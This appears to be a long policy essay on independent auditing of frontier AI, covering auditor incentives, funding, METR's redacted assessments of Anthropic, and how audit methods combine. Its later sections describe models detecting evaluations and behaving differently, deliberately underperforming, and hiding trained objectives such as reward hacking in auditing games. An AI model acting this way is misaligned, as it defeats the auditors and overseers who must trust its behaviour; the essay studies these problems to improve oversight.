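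Assignments would also have to last longer. An auditor can measure a factory's waste in a day, but needs far more time to learn how an AI company builds and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues expect that terms of more than a year may suit settings where auditors have this much to learn first. A term of several years that the company could not cut short would also make auditors worry less about losing next year's contract. But auditors and staff would have longer to become friends, which is one reason for rules that limit how many years in a row an auditor can serve.

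Back-checks suit some kinds of AI evidence, such as hacking tests. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests on the same model version and compare the scores. A conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is very low would be much harder to check, because it depends on judgement and the true answer may never be known. Paying auditors for accuracy has the same problem. The colleges in Gujarat supplied a measurement for auditors to match, but an AI auditor who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team's judgement would have a reason to guess what that team would think.

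If there were ten company-wide AI audits a year, back-checking 20% of them would cover two, too few to rank auditors. Sampling individual tests within each audit would give more data. The second team would also need some independence from the first, because members of a small profession may hesitate to embarrass one another. The Gujarat colleges belonged to a separate class of auditor that could never compete to audit these plants. Government institutes might do the back-checks in AI.

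Duflo and colleagues note that when a few auditors dominate a market, each has more reputation to protect and so a better incentive to do careful work, even if the client pays. They add that recent American experience suggests this incentive is not enough without regulatory oversight. AI also has few clients, so an auditor who offends one loses a large part of the possible work, and that risk probably outweighs the benefit of having few auditors.

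The biggest difference is that the Gujarat audits were compulsory. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure, so an assigned auditor did not depend on the plant's goodwill. Enforcement was imperfect, though, and between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no report in each year of the experiment. Most AI companies let evaluators in voluntarily and could turn away an auditor they had not chosen. Random assignment would therefore require a legal duty, or at least a binding promise by the companies.

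### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay the auditor. They do not yet recommend any of them, but in January 2026 they called for progress towards one by the end of the year.

| Who pays | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Rewards auditors who keep the client happy | The company can look for a lenient auditor |
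| All companies, through a levy or pool | No single company controls the fee | Whoever runs the pool can favour lenient auditors |
| An insurer | Rewards accurate estimates of insured losses | Harm outside the policy costs the insurer nothing |
| Government | Removes the commercial tie | Budgets and findings may come under political pressure |
| Philanthropy | Removes the need to please the auditee for money | Donors have views and investments of their own, and may stop giving |
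| Business customers | Rewards finding faults that would hurt customers | Each customer would prefer that others paid |

Who chooses the auditor is a separate question from who pays, and proposals that deal with only one leave a gap. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls on frontier companies to pool their resources in a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first capital. Companies would no longer pay auditors directly, but if each could still pick from the auditors that the fund supports, auditors could still win work by being lenient. Letting the industry's own association run the fund for long is also risky, since lenient audits might suit all its members.

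Brundage and colleagues single out insurers and regulators as payers that merit particular attention. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the mistake, so it has good reason to want the truth. But its losses stop at the policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, it pays the same for a $1 billion accident as for a $50 billion one, and gains little from an audit that could tell them apart. Catastrophic risks are a large part of why people want frontier audits, and insurance is weakest there. Insurers have also approached governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it. (Two co-authors of the paper were at the AI Underwriting Company, which may have an interest in the insurance model.)

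Under the option closest to the Gujarat design, a regulator would collect a levy and appoint the auditors. Auditors would then depend on the regulator instead of the company they audit, and a government courting AI investment may not welcome a damaging report either. Still, this is the only alternative here that resembles something tested in a randomised experiment. The sums are also modest, since $10 million a year would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million or more each. Brundage and colleagues found little empirical evidence on any of the alternatives, which is a good reason to try more than one.

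### Who funds today's evaluators

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier companies, while government institutes have public budgets. The best-funded institute they cite is the UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

METR runs mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

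Philanthropy can pay for a lot of evaluation. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, far more than the usual project grant. When Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, invited proposals for research on AI capability tests in early 2025, it expected to give each project between $200,000 and $5 million.

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. It describes the free tokens, the units in which developers meter this use, as "significant", and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The case for free tokens is strong when METR uses them to test the company that supplied them, because otherwise it would have to pay that company for every test. Free tokens for METR's own engineering are closer to an ordinary gift. METR could resolve most of the doubt about its independence by publishing the tokens' value and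 paying for those it uses for anything other than testing the supplier.

Income is a poor measure of METR's dependence on developers. Its list of updates shows eight assessments between January and early November 2026 that each covered a single developer's models or systems, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. Anthropic supplies none of METR's income, so their relationship would meet any limit on fees, but Anthropic could end most of this work by withdrawing access. A useful independence rule for evaluators would therefore cover the share of work that depends on one company's permission as well as the share of income.

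Donors can also have conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluation groups belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is the chief executive of Guidelight, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds are among METR's supporters. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) also reported attacks on some evaluators over their closeness to the movement.

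An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, while one whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may have a reason to find danger. Such ties do not show that any particular report is wrong, and people in a field this small have probably worked together. But the ties make it more important for evaluators to name their donors, as METR does, and to find out whether those donors have invested in AI companies.

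### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have begun to write independence rules for themselves. In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards, and by November 2026 it had twelve members. The founders include METR, Transluce, RAND and AVERI, the organisation of Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Forum's first standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

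Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1 emphasizes the kind of financial independence they recommend. They cite its rule that payment should not depend on results and its principle that evaluators should choose their own methods. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. On this reading, its employment check misses recent jobs at the auditee, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard is also too lenient about family ties and friendships, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor of the auditee owns part of them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, which could make an audit too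 harsh.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem by inventing an evaluator who co-founded the company he now examines. He has given his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father has invested in the company and funds the evaluator through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace those he gave away. The case is exaggerated, but each kind of tie exists in milder forms, and several together could matter more than any one alone.

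Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about employment and consulting over the past few years, require evaluators to report job offers at once, and extend the questions to close relatives and major donors. If Bak-Coleman is right about recent employment, the standard is weaker on that point than the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who already recommend cooling-off periods.

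Evaluators cannot address Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access by filling in a better form, because the company decides whom to admit next time. Only a law or the company's own commitment to fixed terms could remove that discretion.

Who wrote the rules also matters. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR contributed to. Evaluators know the work better than most outsiders, but they have a reason to avoid writing rules they wouldn't meet themselves.

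### The shortage of qualified people

The main argument against strict independence rules is that they would disqualify too many of the people who can do the job. Many experts on frontier models hold shares in the companies that build them, often because they used to work there. In January 2026, many of these companies were still private, so former employees could not easily sell their shares at short notice. An auditor who has no ties to the industry but doesn't understand it might miss a hidden weakness, and so protect the public no better than a biased auditor would.

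Brundage and colleagues propose different rules for different roles. The lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit, should hold no direct equity in the company being audited and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Other team members may hold equity if they disclose it. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. Any departure from the usual safeguards should come with a prominent explanation.

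Suppose a team is testing the claim that a model cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A former employee of the developer might know how to get the best performance out of the model and could run that part of the tests. The lead auditor would decide what to test, interpret the results and write the conclusion.

The weakness is that the lead auditor may have to trust the specialist. If only the former employee understands the tests, that person can shape the result by trying a little less hard, without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which the lead auditor is a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Lead auditors who must sign have a reason to ask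 hard questions, but they may still not know enough to ask them. It would help more if a second specialist, without ties to that company, repeated part of the work, much as the colleges did in Gujarat.

The shortage may ease. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional-services firms could form partnerships with specialist evaluators, which would bring in people who have never worked for an AI developer. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI labs, although base salary excludes the shares that a company like the one in Bak-Coleman's example can offer. Exceptions that evaluators receive because of the shortage should have an end date, since an organisation that hired its staff under loose rules will have little reason to ask for stricter ones.

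## Whether auditors can publish what they find

An auditor with no conflicts of interest may still be unable to tell the public what it found, because companies usually require outsiders to sign a confidentiality agreement before giving them access. Editorial independence is an auditor's control over its own report. It depends on who chooses the questions and methods, who can remove passages (the redaction right), who can stop publication (a veto), and whether readers learn that the company had these powers or used them.

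If companies can veto the publication of audits, they can distort the public record even if they rarely do so. Suppose auditors complete ten audits, six favourable and four critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. Readers then see six favourable reports out of eight, or 75%, when the true share is 60%. They can't correct for this unless they know how many reports companies blocked.

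The effect of a redaction right depends on what the company removes. In the invented hiring case, the auditor found that the company had left 250 filtered applicants out of its count. If the company removed the name of the firm that supplied the filter, readers would lose little. If it removed the number of filtered applicants as a trade secret, readers would have to take the auditor's verdict on trust. If it removed every mention of the filter, an employer thinking of buying the software would not know to ask about it.

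### From confidential pilots to published reports

METR has worked with several AI companies and often states the terms at the start of its reports, so those reports are a good record of how the terms have changed.

METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude had the weakest terms for publication. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe that work as an audit. METR had done all of it under nondisclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The public would have depended on the developers to disclose any alarming findings.

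By late 2025 METR was publishing reports on OpenAI's models, but only with the company's approval. Its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, opened with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR concluded that further incremental development of such models posed a low risk of runaway acceleration in AI research or of AI systems surviving and spreading outside human control. It relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it assumed they were true. Readers could not tell from the opening note alone whether OpenAI's review had changed anything important.

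METR has sometimes been able to disclose what was redacted from its reports. After its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online reply. They covered details and wording from OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. Readers can learn a good deal from a list like this, even though it reveals almost nothing confidential.

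Anthropic could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. The three METR researchers reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they adjusted some wording and improved a method after its comments but changed none of their conclusions during its review. Anthropic thus allowed them to publish their judgment that its report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Even so, reviewers who know that a company can veto their work may soften a draft before the company sees it.

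The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from earlier in 2026, were stronger. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, so its conclusions were METR's own. One weakness was that METR let companies withdraw without disclosing it publicly, so readers might never have learned of a company that did.

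METR's latest work at Anthropic has the strongest terms in this series. Anthropic has no veto, and METR can tell readers whether redactions matter to its findings.

### Anthropic's commitment

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that frontier companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Krywko reported that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

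Anthropic's promise protects findings better than the evidence for them, because "proprietary" could describe almost anything a company knows and its rivals don't. Anthropic could leave a damaging conclusion in place but remove the numbers behind it without breaking the promise.

Anthropic announced the terms for METR's six-person embedded team on October 15. According to EconoTimes, METR may publish what it finds and Anthropic cannot veto it, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, so it settles disputes to which it is a party. A referee acceptable to both sides and allowed to read the full text could take over that decision with little difficulty.

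### The November assessment

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The question matters because a company whose models help build their successors might advance faster than outsiders can assess the risks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the estimate between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

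*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it studied records and people.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

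The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

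METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a training run to finish.

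The benchmark results alone are compatible with both almost no acceleration and a near tripling. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of other evidence, most of which readers cannot see.

### What Anthropic removed

In a note at the top of the assessment, METR said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. It used this right fully, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss and describing other important redactions where they occurred in the text. Some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

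Redaction affects one of the report's most consequential conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as having observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers therefore know roughly what METR concluded, but can't judge whether it looked hard enough for bottlenecks.

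METR says Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The November report does not show how much Anthropic would remove under the narrower rule.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, granted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said that the missing details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up their research.

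The argument has some merit. If a table showed which parts of research gained most from AI, a rival could copy the approach, and anyone worried about a race between AI companies would want to avoid that. But the table is also commercially valuable to Anthropic. The company has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular one. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

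A METR researcher had argued for a higher standard six weeks earlier. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie. But she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists don't also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. She thought METR had come close to this in its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She wrote that a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

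The November report falls well short of that. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Other scientists' readings would therefore have been especially useful.

Anthropic's reason for redacting fits this report better than it would fit most others. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another's published work on alignment training and monitoring, where the spread of good methods makes everyone safer. But spreading evidence about how to do AI research faster could increase the danger. Readers should be much more suspicious if a company gives the same reason for redacting a report on its monitoring.

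There are ways to let more people check the evidence without handing it to competitors. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Redactions could also expire. Details of how a company conducted research in October 2026 may be of little use to its rivals a year or two later, but readers could still use them to check whether METR had judged well.

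### Does working inside a company weaken an auditor?

Deep access creates some of these publication problems. Someone who tests a public chatbot can usually publish everything they see, but an evaluator with a company laptop learns many confidential facts and needs the company's agreement before sharing them.

The evaluator also has more to lose if the company withdraws access, and the evaluator's staff know this when they decide how to word a criticism.

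Other critics worry that embedded auditors will become loyal to the company. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that these auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights, and enjoy it. The staff become almost their friends, which makes the company harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Cultural capture means that overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee, without any bribe or threat. A captured auditor might believe that a missing log was an innocent mistake because the engineer who should have kept it has always seemed careful.

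Gyges criticised METR's social ties to employees of AI companies in September, before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Embedding adds daily contact with such employees.

Chiodo and Edwards also objected to Amodei's redaction terms. Chiodo said that a company whose first proposal includes a right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial, whatever the stated categories.

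Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison shows that on-site work can be part of serious oversight, but it leaves out the examiners' legal position. They work for a public agency, and a bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their conclusions. Their findings mostly stay confidential, which is easier to accept because the agency can order the bank to change. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it relies mainly on publication, and a redaction limits its influence more than it would limit an examiner's. The comparison is therefore a better argument for a legal right of access than for the present arrangement. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could help fund such evaluators and secure their access and independence.

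A stronger reply to the critics is that outsiders without access can check very little. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private version. Nobody without access could have discovered this, and METR was able to publish it.

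Access to data on unreleased models made a similar difference. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

METR has also published unfavourable findings and kept its access. In May 2026, it wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR released its original review alongside a version updated for Anthropic's planned changes, listed the differences, and advised readers to rely on the original. This helps prevent reviews from being quietly softened, because anyone can see what changed after the company responded. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. In November, METR said that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed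 the company's own early-warning threshold. Cotra, writing under her own name, went further and said that, from her reading, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

This record is evidence that an embedded or invited evaluator can criticise its host. In both reviews, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen to METR's access, or to its draft, if it concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic should stop training a profitable model.

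The November assessment partly supports the critics of redaction. Edwards expected commercial considerations to shape the redactions, and McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for them. Chiodo's claim was too strong, because METR published its main conclusions, reported the disagreement within its team, and told readers how much was missing. A company that had kept a veto could have prevented all of that.

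The assessment is much weaker evidence about loyalty. About nine of its eleven weeks had passed before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Its main conclusion, that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress, also agreed with what the company's leaders were already saying, so either an independent evaluator or a captured one could have written it. Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

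METR's staff seem to have changed their minds. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The internal evidence may have convinced them, or they may have been swayed partly by spending weeks talking to people who already believed in the acceleration. If the evidence were public, other scientists could judge which explanation is right, which is one of Cotra's reasons for wanting it published. While it remains secret, the best test would be to give the same files to a second team with no ties to Anthropic and compare the two teams' conclusions, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

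## Combining different audit methods

Auditors have at least eight methods, all with blind spots, and a second method adds most when its blind spots differ from those of the first. A second team that reads the same files as the first can catch errors of judgment, but neither team will learn of a problem that the files don't record. Finding such a problem requires another kind of evidence.

### What each method finds and misses

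Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. They are easy to repeat, so an auditor can fairly compare two models, or two versions of one model. Their main weakness is construct validity, the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model with a high score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions from 38 domains, may still be untruthful in a specialised field. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A model may have seen the questions in training, and once every model scores near the top, the scores no longer distinguish them.

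Red-teamers search for failures instead of sampling typical use. One success proves that a weakness exists, but the number of successes is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will run into it, because the testers chose prompts likely to cause trouble. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives the same caution about its own automated tests and uses their scores only to compare models with one another. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the results depend on the testers' skill.

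Statistical tests of outcomes examine a system's decisions on real or realistic cases. The comparison of men's and women's selection rates in the invented hiring case is one example. Such tests can reveal unequal treatment that nobody intended and no document mentions, but they don't explain its cause, and they cover only the people in the data.

They are also weak on rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An auditor who sees no failure in *n* tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gave the 1% limit for 300 failed hacking attempts, and is a good approximation for more than about 30 tests. After 3,000 clean tests the limit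 falls to 0.1%, but at a rate just under that, a chatbot that handles ten million conversations a day could still fail in nearly 10,000 of them.

The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the auditor notices every failure. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were recorded, and advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. If an auditor's grading software catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

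Inspecting a model's internals can reveal information that never appears in its answers, though the auditor still has to interpret it. Analysing the training data can show which personal details the model might leak. However, these datasets are large and expensive to search, and bias in the data does not translate simply into bias in the model. Mökander and colleagues cite evidence that biased data can sometimes help a model recognise bias and, after further training on human feedback, avoid it.

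Documents record what a company planned, promised and decided. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers can find gaps in such a report's argument, but they start from evidence the company selected. Interviews can uncover practices that nobody wrote down, if the people who know about them are willing to talk. Auditors can also interview users, whose experience of a product may not show up in any log.

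Incident records describe failures that happened, including kinds that no tester thought of. They come too late to protect the people harmed, and they leave out whatever nobody noticed or reported. A company that looks hard for problems may have a longer list than a careless one, so an auditor needs to know how the company compiled its list.

The employment-gap filter in the hiring case shows how much the choice of audit method can matter. An auditor who fed made-up résumés directly to the scoring model would have missed the filter, because it runs before the model. Inspecting the model's weights and training data would not have revealed it either. A red-teamer might have happened to find it by submitting a résumé with a gap through the company's website. A design document, an engineer willing to discuss the system, or a complaint from a rejected applicant could have pointed the auditor directly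 to it.

### How much a second method adds

Suppose one audit method misses 40 out of 100 flaws and a second misses 50. The number that both miss depends on how well the second method does on the 40 flaws the first missed. If their errors are independent, the second misses half of those 40, so both miss 20 of the 100 flaws (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

If the methods share a weakness, the second may miss all 40 that the first missed, and the auditor has paid for it without finding anything new. At the other extreme, it may catch all 40. The same two miss rates can therefore give a combined miss rate anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

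A method that performs poorly alone can add more to a combined audit than one that performs well. Suppose a third method misses 70 of the 100 flaws, but only 12 of the 40 that the first method missed. Using the first and third methods together leaves 12 flaws undetected, compared with 20 for the first and second methods when their errors were independent.

Audits can be less independent than they seem, especially when AI systems do the auditing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. On one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. An auditor who uses one company's model to check the work of another's may therefore get a much less independent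 check than expected.

### Evaluation awareness as a shared weakness

Some weaknesses shared by different audit methods come from the system being audited. One example is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is probably being tested. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulated workplaces can all give the same false reassurance.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 flaws appear only when the model does not suspect a test, so the first two methods both miss all 30. Since the methods miss 40 and 50 flaws in total, they must miss 10 and 20 of the other 70. Even if their errors on those 70 are independent, both will miss about three of them, so about 33 flaws go undetected instead of 20. More tests of the same sort could not reduce that number below 30, but a review of incident records that caught just a third of the 30 hidden flaws would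 reduce it to about 23.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced this suspicion in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the behaviour an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

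A model might also react to the person running the test. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues working with the non-profit AI lab Transluce, tested this possibility. They gave models the same tasks and changed only the user's apparent identity. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The tasks, such as estimating the model's own chance of solving a hard problem, had nothing to do with who was asking.

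The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said and 1.5 points less confident that they could solve hard problems. They also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. For a few individuals, the shifts were several times larger. In a comparison between one prominent AI researcher and ordinary users across 24 models from six families, 22 models reported lower confidence in their own behaviour when the user seemed to be the researcher, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

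In the main experiment, the models' reasoning mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%, although the researchers had only summaries of that reasoning. Some older models had mentioned the user in up to 64% of cases, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. The changes in behaviour persisted even as these mentions became rarer. Testing a model's behaviour and reading its reasoning for signs of suspicion can therefore both fail at the same time. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated, and acknowledged that this was far from enough.

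People who audit AI models are more likely than most to have names or employers that a model recognises, so they could repeat a sample of their tests under ordinary identities and compare the results. A model can react to a famous name without recognising that it is being tested, and Zhong and colleagues did not find models hiding dangerous behaviour from auditors.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model without it detecting the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, was not convinced by sampling real interactions, because it does not let auditors anticipate problems. Both have a point, since samples of real use can reveal behaviour that a model would not show in a test, while tests can reveal problems that have not yet arisen in real use. Documents and training data are also useful because their contents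 do not change when an auditor inspects them.

### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws real audits miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Researchers can get around this with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, getting a high score in training by means the designers did not intend. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Auditors can therefore uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but the sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true success rate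 anywhere from about 20% to 99%. *AuditBench* also cites an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI auditors, which they can restart as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the hidden-objective game using chat, interpretability tools (which help people make sense of a model's internal activity) and a search engine for the training data. It solved the game in 13% of attempts. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, at least for these agents. In one example, the agent noticed a pattern in a model's internals suggesting that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed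 this by chatting with it.

The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose from 13% to 42%. Four fully independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the copies probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step sometimes failed to recognise the right answer. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

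Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games from 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring one country's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using one of two techniques. An AI auditor, usually equipped with one extra tool, chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool.

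| What the AI auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the model continues raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, where the model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, where the auditor supplies the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
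| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
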